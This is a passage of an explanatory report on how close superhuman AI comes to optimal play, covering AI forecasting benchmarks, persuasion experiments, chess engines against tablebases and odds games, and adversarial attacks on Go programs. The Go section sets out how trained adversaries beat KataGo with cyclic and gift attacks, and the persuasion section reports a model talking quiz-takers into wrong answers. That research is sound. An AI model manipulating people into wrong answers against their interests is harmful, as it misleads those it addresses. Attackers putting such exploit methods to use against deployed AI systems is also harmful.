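p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. For events that happen 30% of the time, the first term is 0.21. A forecaster who says 50% for each of them scores 0.25 on average, one who says 40% scores 0.22, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.21. A forecaster at 0.22 can therefore improve by only 0.01.

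But the value of p depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose a better-informed forecaster can divide the same events into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance and one with a 50% chance. The average chance is still 30%, but the first term is now 0.09 for one group and 0.25 for the other, for an average of 0.17. So 0.21 was only the lowest score possible with the first forecaster's information. To show that people forecast nearly as well as possible, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that no agent could find much more relevant information than people do, or make better use of it.

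In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should fall at the human level. Forecasting has improved repeatedly within living memory. Philip Tetlock began to study it systematically around 1985 and later identified "superforecasters", a small group who outperform everyone else. Around 2015 the forecasting platform Metaculus developed better ways to combine many people's predictions. The AI Futures Project suspects that someone writing in 1980 would have put the ceiling at the level of professional pundits, and someone writing in 2010 at the level of a single superforecaster. Humans also evolved on the savanna, where nothing rewarded them for making probability forecasts as accurate as possible.

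These are good reasons to doubt that the ceiling is exactly at the current human record. They are weaker evidence of how far above that record it is, because gains could be shrinking as forecasters approach the ceiling. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have little room for improvement and calls it a well-chosen example.

### AI against expert forecasters

*ForecastBench*, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions concern published data, such as economic figures, and half come from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute's earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led the best AI by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. The institute's central estimate was that AI would match them in November 2026.

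AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters by July. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top system came from Cassi AI, a company whose program breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the superforecasters (p = 0.41), and neither did the accuracy of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values between 0.14 and 0.16). These results are compatible with equal accuracy but also with a modest gap in either direction.

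The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures steadily improving AI against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

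Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same new questions. It invites 10 Pro forecasters, chosen for their records, and combines their predictions. The opposing team is the 10 bots that score best on a separate set of questions. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, both teams answered 99 scored questions in spring 2026, on subjects from elections to petrol prices. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' answers.

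For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome, divided by the probability the Pros gave it. Zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages so far:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
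| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

If the Pros give the true outcome a 60% chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 49%, and −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%. The summer difference is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

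Bots have also done well in open competition. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He reports changing his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). As of August 20, bots ranked first, fourth and fifth in that summer's Metaculus Cup.

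Claims that AI had already caught up by 2025 rest on weaker evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system as indistinguishable from superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111. But the system answered questions whose outcomes were already known, so some answers could have leaked into its search results. Metaculus, in its review *AI Forecasting in 2026*, considers the report the most careful of its kind but doesn't accept such tests as proof of parity. The newer results on *ForecastBench* and Metaculus are more convincing because the systems predicted events that had not happened yet.

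### Does forecasting have a low ceiling?

These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction so far, since no AI system has clearly outperformed a team of trained people. But we would see the same results if AI were on its way past the human level. If people are near the ceiling, the bots' scores should level off, but if AI continues to gain about 0.015 Brier points a year, the rate the Forecasting Research Institute measured before AI reached parity, its lead should become visible within a year or two. The Metaculus score improved too little between spring and summer to favor either explanation.

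People may also become better forecasters by using AI. The Metaculus review cites an experiment with 991 participants in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. A person with a much stronger assistant might be hard to beat, but Narayanan and Kapoor described a contest in which people have only simple tools.

Prediction markets provide a hint about how accurate forecasts can be. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 *ForecastBench* entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. It found that 442 of the entries were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest.

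Most of the entries scored worse than the market price because of avoidable errors, so their scores don't show that the price is close to the best possible forecast. Forecasters had seen the price from ten days earlier, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by submitting that price unchanged. There is also some evidence, from a small sample, that forecasters can improve on the market price. On the 57 market questions with known results, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, where lower is better.

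The limit on forecasting accuracy probably varies with the type of question. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Experts he spoke to thought it still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how much an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Since some people already do better on conditional questions, chance alone can't explain the AI's errors on them.

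### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder to score than forecasting because the result depends on who is listening and what they stand to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, so a test of it has to give the listeners a reason to resist.

In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took an online quiz that paid them for correct answers while a persuader tried to talk them into particular answers, some of them wrong. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. The quiz-takers followed the model's suggestions more often than the human's, whether the suggestions were right or wrong.

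This counts against the prediction, but the human persuaders were not trained professionals, and the people they tried to persuade had little to lose from a wrong quiz answer. The same model might do no better than a skilled fraudster at talking someone out of their savings. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be, but it is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified.

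The AI Futures Project's objection also applies to persuasion. Someone who had never left a small village would probably underestimate how charismatic a person can be, and we may likewise underestimate how persuasive anything can be if we judge by the most persuasive people alive. Even if nothing could be more persuasive than those people, an AI that matched them could have far more influence because it could hold millions of conversations at once.

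### Returns on greater ability

Performance on a task can grow much faster or slower than the ability behind it. In 2013 Yudkowsky raised the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much an AI gains from using one improvement in its thinking to make another.

Suppose each unit of improvement leads to k further units. The total gain is then

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is 0.5, the total approaches 2, and if k is 0.9, it approaches 10. If k stays at 1 or above, the gains continue until something else stops them. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. He thought human evolution was evidence against sharply falling returns, because a brain about four times the size of a chimpanzee's was enough to produce science and industry. That evidence is indirect, since natural selection enlarged and rewired brains, while an AI would redesign itself.

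A large k would not raise the limit on performance at any particular task. If reinvestment made a machine's aim ten times more precise every year, the machine could plan only about 1.4 more pinball bounces ahead each year, and these gains would stop once its aim was precise to the scale of atoms. The same machine might improve much faster at writing software, where chaos matters little and computation is mostly what limits progress.

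In 2017, Kaj Sotala, a writer on advanced AI, used research on human expertise to ask how far a system could surpass people. According to this research, experts rely heavily on recognizing patterns and mentally simulating what would happen next. An experienced firefighter may recognize a type of fire at once, imagine how a plan would work, and change the plan if they foresee a problem. People need years of practice to learn such patterns and can mentally simulate only a few interacting factors. A machine could learn from many more cases and simulate more factors at once.

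Practice makes people expert mainly where events follow regular patterns and people can see their mistakes, as in chess. It helps much less with predicting distant political events. A machine that learns from experience would face the same obstacle, though it might detect patterns too faint for a person to notice. Sotala concluded that the limits on prediction are real but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. Chess games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces give a more direct measure of how much extra skill is worth.

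### Why a low ceiling brings an agent closer to optimal

Low ceilings on what intelligence can achieve are a reason to expect superhuman systems to come close to optimal agents. An optimal agent faces the same ceilings because it also has to act on limited information and can't, for example, predict coin tosses.

Let H be the human level of performance on a task, A the agent's level and C the ceiling. Then

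(A − H) + (C − A) = C − H.

The first term is the agent's lead over humans and the second is how far it falls short of optimal. Together they make up the whole distance between humans and the ceiling. If that distance is small, an agent that is better than humans must also be close to optimal. Suppose people score 75 on two tasks, one with a ceiling of 80 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000:

| | Low ceiling | High ceiling |
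|---|---|---|
| Human score | 75 | 75 |
| Best possible score | 80 | 1,000 |
| Largest possible lead over humans | 5 | 925 |
| Shortfall of a superhuman agent | less than 5 | less than 925 |

Suppose the highest possible score is 80 on one task and 1,000 on another. An agent that scores 78 on the first task is within 2 points of optimal. An agent that scores 500 on the second could be far better than any person and still have half the optimal score. The systems with the largest lead over people may therefore be the furthest from optimal.

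A small shortfall in the score can also matter a lot in practice if an agent can exploit it many times. Suppose a market gives each of a thousand unrelated events a 50% chance, and the true chance is 55%. The market's average Brier score is only 0.0025 worse than the best possible. But a trader who knows the true chance and bets $1 at even odds on each event will make $100 on average, with about a 99.9% chance of ending up ahead.

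The trader can also predict which way the market's estimates are wrong, so the market is not efficient relative to her, even though its score is almost perfect. Alexander describes a possible real case. He writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one in September. One surprise proves little, since 5% events sometimes happen, and some experts doubt that there is a general problem. But if forecasters keep underestimating progress, anyone who notices can improve on the best forecasts by expecting faster progress.

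## How far are the best chess programs from perfect play?

Computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, so researchers can compare a program's moves in those positions with perfect play.

Endgame tablebases are databases that store the result of perfect play from every arrangement of a given set of pieces. To build one, a computer lists all the arrangements, finds those that are checkmate, and works backward from them. A position is won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and it is lost if every legal move gives the opponent a won position. Any position that remains when this process stops is a draw.

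The complete seven-piece tablebases cover about 424 trillion positions. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece set, which takes up 63 tebibytes and covers many of the eight-piece positions that come up in practice. A game starts with 32 pieces, far too many for a tablebase.

A tablebase also shows which moves are mistakes, meaning those that turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that only delays a win is not a mistake, and a player in a lost position can't make one.

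### Choosing moves without search

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023), Sadmine, Husna and Müller tested the two leading programs on about 18 million endgame positions. They used every legal position, leaving out mirror images, from 11 types of ending with three or four pieces, and a random 1% of such positions from six types with five pieces. In the main test, each program chose moves using only its neural network, without searching ahead.

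| Positions | Stockfish's mistakes | Leela's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All won positions | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| All drawn positions | 1.67% | 1.07% |
| Queen against rook, drawn | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn, drawn | 7.5% | 3.55% |
| Queen and rook against pawn, drawn | 0.54% | 3.44% |

A beginner could have spotted some of these mistakes. In 173 of 18,081 winning positions with a queen against a bare king, Leela's network chose a move that threw away the win, either by losing the queen or by allowing stalemate.

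Some of the mistakes also followed a pattern. When White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the won positions the Stockfish network misplayed, but in only 57.5% of those it played correctly. A mistake was therefore about five times as likely when the pawn was under attack as when it was safe. Human players usually take such a pawn, according to Sadmine and colleagues. Someone who knew the pattern could have predicted where the network would tend to go wrong, so the network on its own is not efficient relative to that person in these endings.

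### What search corrects

Both programs normally search through possible continuations before they move, and even a small search removes most of the mistakes. Sadmine and colleagues let each program examine up to 400 positions per move in four sets of endings where the difference between the two had been statistically significant. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the gap between them narrowed.

An earlier study of Leela gives exact rates. Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), varied the number of simulations, each of which extends the search by roughly one position. These are the results for drawn positions with a queen against a rook, the hardest set they tested:

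| Simulations per move | Share of moves that were mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.01% |
| 400 | 0.0293% |
| 800 | 0.0141% |
| 1,600 | 0.00117% |

The last figure is about one mistake in 85,000 positions. With three pieces on the board, 400 simulations were enough for perfect play.

The mistakes that remained after a 400-simulation search in this ending were all in positions where the result depended on a long sequence of moves. Elsewhere, Haque and colleagues describe a position in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion against a king and rook. Either of two king moves wins, but Leela chose a third that only draws until the search reached about 12,000 simulations. In another position, the network alone chose the winning move, but a search of up to 1,600 simulations overrated an alternative and chose that instead. From 2,700 simulations, the search settled on the winning move.

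Sandmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer test outside the simplest endings. They gave Leela's full engine their 8,648 puzzles, all of which its network gets wrong without search. With 2,048 positions per search, the engine solved 99.1%. It failed on 71 puzzles at every search size they tried.

The two tablebase studies say little about how the best programs play today. Both used versions that are now several years old, on positions that a computer had generated rather than ones that arose in games. Sadmine and colleagues also set both programs to a playing strength of 2850, close to that of the best humans and hundreds of points below Stockfish's full strength. The figure is an Elo rating. In the Elo system, a player who is rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

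E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

Stockfish gains little, if any, strength from endgame tablebases, which record perfect play for positions with few pieces. *Tablebase suggestion*, a 2026 discussion on the chess programming forum TalkChess, includes a test in which Stockfish played 50,000 fast games against a copy of itself that could consult the six-piece tablebases. The version without them scored 49.82%, a deficit of 1.26 Elo points with a margin of error of 1.46. Nearly all of the gap between Stockfish and perfect play, whatever its size, must therefore come from earlier in the game.

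### Evidence from full games

Nobody knows the perfect move in most middlegame positions, but game results can still prove that a player erred. A position has only one correct result. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna et al.) points out that two perfect players would therefore always draw, or the same color would always win. When strong programs play themselves, both White and Black win games, so the programs must sometimes err.

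Engine developers use a related method, in which two programs play each opening twice, switching colors in between. A perfect player could never lose such a pair of games, because if the opening was already lost for its side in one game, it would win the other. The Stockfish developers report that version 18 won four times as many pairs against version 17 as it lost. Version 19, released in 2026, won more than three times as many against version 18 as it lost, for a gain of up to 44 Elo points, or a score of about 56%. Since versions 18 and 19 each lost some pairs to the other, neither is perfect.

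The strongest rivals can also beat Stockfish in individual games, though not over a whole match. Uski (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, reports that Stockfish beat a program called Reckless 59–41 in April in the final of the main computer championship. Organizers start these games from selected openings because top programs draw nearly every game from the normal starting position.

Where no tablebase exists, researchers can also find errors by checking whether a program's evaluations contradict each other. If neither side can castle, flipping a chess position left to right doesn't change the result of perfect play, so a program should evaluate both versions equally. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found that Leela and Stockfish each gave different evaluations to some pairs of equivalent positions. At least one evaluation in each pair must be wrong, though a program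 can misjudge a position and still choose the right move.

Draws are harder to interpret. Edwards (2023) reports in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that strong correspondence events, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, now regularly end with every game drawn. Hans Berliner won the fifth correspondence world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

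This could mean that play is almost perfect, or that imperfect play is enough to draw. Most experts believe the starting position is a draw. If it is a draw by a wide margin, both sides can make many small mistakes without changing the result, and the final score won't show them.

### Estimates of the remaining gap

University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of course notes by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, offers a way to bound the gap. Suppose Stockfish 17 could score at least 25% against any possible opponent, even a perfect one. Then no player's rating could exceed Stockfish's by more than the lead that gives an expected score of 75%:

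D = 400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25) ≈ 191 points.

Regan rounds this to 200, which would put the limit in the 3800s. He considers the 25% assumption plausible if the program has plenty of time and varies its moves a little. If the program always played the same way, an opponent who knew it well could steer toward positions where it errs.

Nobody can test the assumption without a perfect player, and Regan's other methods give conflicting estimates. He fitted lines relating people's ratings to the quality of their moves, then extended the lines to perfect play. The line based on how often players choose the engine's top move reaches a rating above 5000 for players who always choose it. The line based on the average size of errors reaches 3193, a rating that programs have already surpassed. Regan warns that the engine analysis behind these lines is too weak to measure play above about 3100.

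The engine tester Frank Quisinsky gives an independent but rougher estimate in *Max. possible Elo with an balanced book, error-bar ... some logical things!*. He guesses that even much weaker programs would draw some games against a perfect player from balanced openings. From this, he puts the maximum possible Elo rating at 3750 to 3800, compared with 3575 for Stockfish 18. Both estimates imply that a perfect player would score around three-quarters of the points against a recent version of Stockfish. They could both be badly wrong, but a gap of this size would fit the steady gains between versions.

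### Moves that people found and engines missed

It seems that a program could be 200 rating points short of perfect play and still make no error that an unaided amateur can find, but correspondence players have found some.

In 2017, Edwards played a new bishop move against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards described the move as "human inspired and computer confirmed." A shallow search rejects it because Black appears to win a piece. But four moves later, the bishop captures a pawn next to Black's king and White is winning. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position a month later and played a different move.

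In another game, the engines of the time favored a line that kept an extra pawn but let Black set up a blockade and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning ending. These games suggest that the Arbital list of ability levels was a little early in placing chess close to efficiency in 2016, at least relative to a skilled person with an engine and plenty of time.

Such chances have become rare. In a game from the world final that began in 2020, Edwards tried to make his opponent advance a pawn three squares, after which he expected to win. Forcing the first advance took 37 moves. He thought he could force a second, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw. He changed plans, and the game was drawn. He now thinks the main hope for humans is this kind of slow maneuvering behind fixed pawns, where the benefit of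 a plan may lie too far ahead for a search to find.

### Perfect play and the best play against people

Suppose someone had a tablebase for all 32 pieces, and it showed that the starting position is a draw. A player who chose at random among the moves that keep the draw would never lose from there. But nearly every opening move probably keeps the draw, so this player would be as likely to open with a pointless pawn push at the edge of the board as with a center pawn. It would often reach awkward positions that are barely drawn, and many opponents could easily draw against it. Stockfish makes real mistakes, but it would probably beat those opponents more often.

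The best move therefore depends on the opponent. Suppose a program in a drawn position can play a safe move or set a trap. Against a certain human, the safe move wins 10% of the time and otherwise draws. The trap wins 80% of the time and loses the other 20%, when the human finds the one difficult reply that refutes it.

| | Against this human | Against a perfect player |
|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × ½ = 0.55 | 0.5 |
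| Trap | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 0 |

A tablebase would classify the trap as a mistake, but an optimal agent that wanted points and knew these probabilities would set it. H. G. Muller made the same point in reply to Quisinsky, saying that a perfect player might not earn the highest rating because a player who takes risks could win more often against fallible opponents. An observer can't be sure that a program's departure from perfect play is an error without knowing what the program assumes about its opponent.

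Even positions that an engine rates as equal can favor one side when people play them. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, selected 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rates within a tenth of a pawn of equality. People had reached them 16.1 million times on Lichess in October 2025. After adjusting for the players' ratings, Park found that a typical position raised or lowered White's score by about two percentage points.

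To check whether these shifts were noise, Park split the accounts into two groups. On average, a position that favored White by two points more than similar openings did in one group favored White by about 1.4 points more in the other. The side with the worse results also spent longer thinking. Park acknowledges that the position itself may not be the cause, since people who choose an opening may know it unusually well. If the position is the cause, a program that could identify which equal positions people find difficult could gain a little by steering toward them, without doing worse against a perfect opponent.

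### Winning without a knight, a rook or a queen

Much larger gains are possible when a program starts so far behind that a perfect opponent would easily beat it, as in odds chess, where the stronger player begins with fewer pieces. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains how volunteers adapted Leela for these games. They trained its network further on games in which it started without one knight against a program that imitates strong human players, so it learned which positions such players tend to misplay.

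This version played 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and scored 83%, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. The best earlier result at a similar pace was another program's. Komodo Dragon scored 33% in three matches against grandmasters, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. The opponents differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that training against humanlike play helped a great deal.

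The results below come from several kinds of event. Times are the human player's allowance for the game, plus the seconds added per move.

| Opponents | Leela starts without | Time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman, 18 games | a knight | 15 min + 10 s | 83% |
| Hikaru Nakamura | a knight | blitz | 88% |
| Nakamura, 14 games | a rook | 3 min + 2 s | 68% |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 59 games | a rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 75% |
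| Jerusalem event, 31 games | a rook | 90 min + 30 s | 71% |

Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, had expected Leela's missing rook to help him more than it did. Nakamura also drew a match of even faster games in which Leela started without its queen.

The most careful test was held at a chess club in Jerusalem on November 29, 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that 19 strong players took part, with prize money for wins and draws and precautions against cheating. Leela ran on home computers, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Starting without a rook, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The players' average rating was 2166, and Leela's results matched those of a player rated 2321, though many of its opponents were teenagers who may have been stronger than their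 ratings.

A player with an extra rook has a winning position and only has to avoid losing the advantage. Few players managed this against Leela, because it kept the position complicated until they overlooked something. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, as Lichess measures it using Stockfish, and some players lost with an accuracy of 90–92%.

Leela is less able to overcome a material deficit when its human opponents have more time to think. In blitz games against top grandmasters, Leela without a rook performed at a 2909 level, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. In slow games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that an international master rated about 2400 could score 50% with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 with an extra knight. This is what one would expect if Leela wins because its opponents can't calculate everything in time, since more time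 helps them keep their extra material.

The odds version of Leela also has at least one habit that people can predict. It plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% despite the handicap, so when the opening goes badly, it often allows a draw by repetition. This makes sense against a master, but weaker players tend to accept the draw, and Leela would probably have scored more against them by playing on. Anyone who knows the opponent's rating could improve on its choice, so the program is not efficient relative to them in those positions, even though it can beat most of them without a rook.

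Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a contest with an even larger handicap. Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights, and the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games would win $300. The bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, which allowed three minutes per player, so the organizer added an extra second per move. Grandmasters and international masters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed before anyone won the prize. The winner, Jeffery Xiong, had a losing score on his first day but finished 20–14 overall, and said that practice against the version that gives up its queen had helped him. Nobody else who played a substantial number of games reached an even score.

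Ordinary online games are much more numerous but less reliable as evidence. Leela's odds versions had played over a million of them by December 6, 2025. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of part of this record, gives reasons to think the record overstates the program's strength. People who start winning tend to stop playing or switch to a smaller advantage, and many play worse than usual because they copy Leela's fast pace. The games are unrated, so people may also resign sooner than they would in a serious game. One user played more than a thousand games, enough to distort the results for a rating band.

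Practice can improve a human's results against an engine that gives up a piece at the start. One player with a blitz rating of about 2470 lost the first few games against Leela when it played without its queen. The player kept going for about 70 games, slowly worked out how to beat it, and stopped after reaching a score above 50%.

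## Does superhuman skill remove mistakes that people can exploit? The evidence from Go

Strong chess players usually need an extra piece to beat the best programs. In Go, an expert who knows one particular strategy can beat a superhuman program even after giving it a large head start.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

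KataGo is the strongest Go program with publicly available code. Like the chess program Leela, it combines a neural network with a search, and each "visit" adds roughly one position to the search. KataGo learns by playing against itself, which is called self-play. Training then adjusts the network to match the moves the search rated highest and the results of the games.

### An opponent trained to find mistakes

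Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, called the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the numbers inside it. Training went as follows:

1. The adversary started with a random network and played against an early, weak version of KataGo.
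2. To choose a move, it searched ahead and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.
4. Once it was winning often enough, it faced a later version of KataGo or one that searched more.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

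The researchers trained a new adversary the same way against the protected version, and it found what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring and wins.

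This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs.

People can also carry out the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that lead, a human professional could expect to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more leading programs.

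KataGo's estimates were as bad as its moves. In the games it lost, it typically gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the adversary captured the ring, sometimes one move before. Let X be 1 if KataGo wins and 0 if it loses, and let A be its estimate. Someone who knows which adversary it is facing would expect

E[X − A | H] ≈ 0.03 − 0.99 = −0.96.

This would be zero for an epistemically efficient program. The observer could correct KataGo's estimate from earlier results alone, without knowing the rules of Go. But KataGo learned to estimate results from games against itself, and this opponent plays very differently.

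### Three attempts to fix it

Such a flaw seems easy to remove in Go, because the programs play far above human level and people can explain the cyclic attack to a novice. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each one.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defense. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which someone was carrying out a cyclic attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting versions never lost to the original adversary. But a new adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. That is eight times the search that the researchers consider enough for superhuman play. Training the new adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

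This adversary used a "gift attack" that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, and then can't capture one in return because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids.

KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and a newer cyclic attack to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. This adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits, although training it took 9% as much computing power as training KataGo.

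For the second defense, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and defense. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once KataGo stopped improving, they trained the adversary to beat the new version. The final KataGo handled all the attacks it had trained against, losing only a few percent of those games.

The researchers then trained a fresh adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo, and won 81% of games against it at 512 visits with yet another cyclic attack. The cyclic attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. People find all of them about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defense against one often failed against the next.

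The nine rounds also seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. When both versions used 4,096 visits, the original beat the defended one in 66% of games, a lead of about 115 Elo points. The researchers had expected the defended version to lose some strength. A developer whose users mostly play ordinary games might reasonably leave the flaw in place, just as the delivery company skipped checks that cost more than they saved.

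The third defense used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyzes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods of points. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

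The transformer had the same weakness. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, and even the original adversary, without any training against it, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The 78% is less striking than the earlier results because the adversary's total training took more than four times as much computing power as the transformer's. However, most of that computing power went into training the original adversary, and adapting it to the transformer took less than the transformer's own training.

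*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Tseng et al., 2024) reports that a hybrid of the two types of network judges cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but still gets some wrong.

### Human robustness

Tseng and colleagues also proposed a test that comes close to instrumental efficiency. In this test, an all-knowing observer watches a program play and can ask a person of ordinary skill to take over for some of its moves. The person gets no hindsight and no hint about what to play. The program is not "human-robust" if there are moments at which the person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result than the program.

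None of the defended programs passed. An amateur can defend against the attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group before the ring is captured. Against the gift attack, the amateur only needs to avoid giving away the two stones.

The test of human robustness differs from efficiency because the observer chooses when the person takes over. Suppose an amateur disagrees with KataGo on 100 moves, and her move is better in only two cases. If she can't tell which two, she would do worse by replacing all 100 moves, so KataGo could still be efficient relative to her. But if she understood those two positions well enough to choose the better move reliably, the observer could have her take over only there, and KataGo would fail the test.

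Someone who has learned the cyclic attack doesn't need the observer. She knows which positions to look for and what KataGo should do in them, so KataGo isn't instrumentally efficient relative to her in those positions. The definition of human robustness is also looser than efficiency because it ignores small improvements. In Go, Tseng and colleagues count only changes that turn a loss into a win.

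Researchers also measured how much computing power an adversary needs, as a share of what its target's training used. Winning half the games can't require more than 100%, because training a second copy of the target would be enough. Published figures, such as 6% for the gift attack, are upper limits on the share needed, since someone might find a method that uses less.

### Newer programs and other games

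Tseng and colleagues' win rates may not apply to KataGo's newer networks. The May 2024 version they attacked was one of the smaller networks. That same month, KataGo's developers introduced a larger type of network that they expected to be by far the strongest yet, and the program's 2026 updates added experimental support for training transformers.

KataGo also lost a match in July 2026 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, but for different reasons. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he received a two-stone handicap because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the handicap was worth about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game plus 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns.

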